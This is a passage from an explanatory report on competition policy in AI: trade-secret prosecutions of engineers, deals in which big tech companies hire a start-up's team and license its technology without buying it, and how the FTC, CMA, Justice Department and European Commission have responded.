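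Trade-secret law applies everywhere in the United States, but it protects specific information, not a person's general skill. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers while he was setting up a business in China. In 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer it accused of taking secrets before joining OpenAI, and a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. Both cases relied on traceable files. A researcher who remembers which experiments failed leaves no such evidence. Nobody has measured whether such cases discourage researchers from moving.

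### Hiring a start-up's staff without buying it

Large companies also recruit whole teams at once by hiring a start-up's founders and best researchers and paying for a licence to its technology, while leaving the start-up formally independent. American law requires advance notice of large purchases of shares or assets, but generally not of hiring people or taking a non-exclusive licence.

| Deal | Date | Reported value |
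|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion |
| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $20 billion |

Most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees went to Microsoft, and about 30 of Character.AI's 130 went to Google. All four deals moved researchers to companies rich in compute, though they don't show how researchers move in general. Such a deal can also remove a potential competitor in a few days. The researchers don't always stay. Noam Shazeer, for example, left Google for OpenAI. In October 2026, according to Zhou, Nvidia was considering a similar deal for the core team of Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models.

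Regulators have begun to treat such deals as mergers but have not stopped any. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in 2024 that it had the power to review Microsoft's deal with Inflection, then cleared it because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. Germany's competition office also considered the deal a merger, but found that Inflection did too little business in Germany for German law to apply. A test based on current business is poorly suited to AI start-ups, which may have few customers today and whose value lies in what their staff might build later.

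### What competition authorities have done

On 23 July 2024 the heads of the FTC, the US Justice Department's antitrust division, the European Commission's competition arm and the CMA issued a joint statement on generative AI. They named specialised chips, substantial compute, data at scale and specialist technical expertise as inputs that a few companies could come to control. They also worried that dominant companies would extend their power into AI and could use investments and partnerships to steer firms that might otherwise compete with them. The statement set out principles for the agencies' work, including fair dealing and interoperability (the ability of rival products to work together), but did not commit them to any particular case.

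Competition regulators looked most closely at partnerships between AI developers and large technology companies. In January 2025, an FTC staff report on Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic found that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. It warned that this could limit other companies' access to compute and engineers. The CMA examined the same partnerships and concluded in each case that it lacked the power to intervene. It found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it.

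The Justice Department initially wanted the search remedy to force Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. In March 2025 it dropped that demand and asked for advance notice of future investments instead. The European Commission has concentrated on data and distribution. In December 2025 it opened investigations into whether Google uses publishers' content for AI on unfair terms and whether Meta unfairly excludes rival AI assistants from WhatsApp.

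The agencies have gone furthest on data, which rivals can copy more easily than the other three inputs in the joint statement. None of these decisions has made a company share its chips or release its researchers. A rule that gave smaller developers fair access to cloud compute would more directly affect who can build frontier models. The FTC's report describes the contracts that such a rule would have to change.
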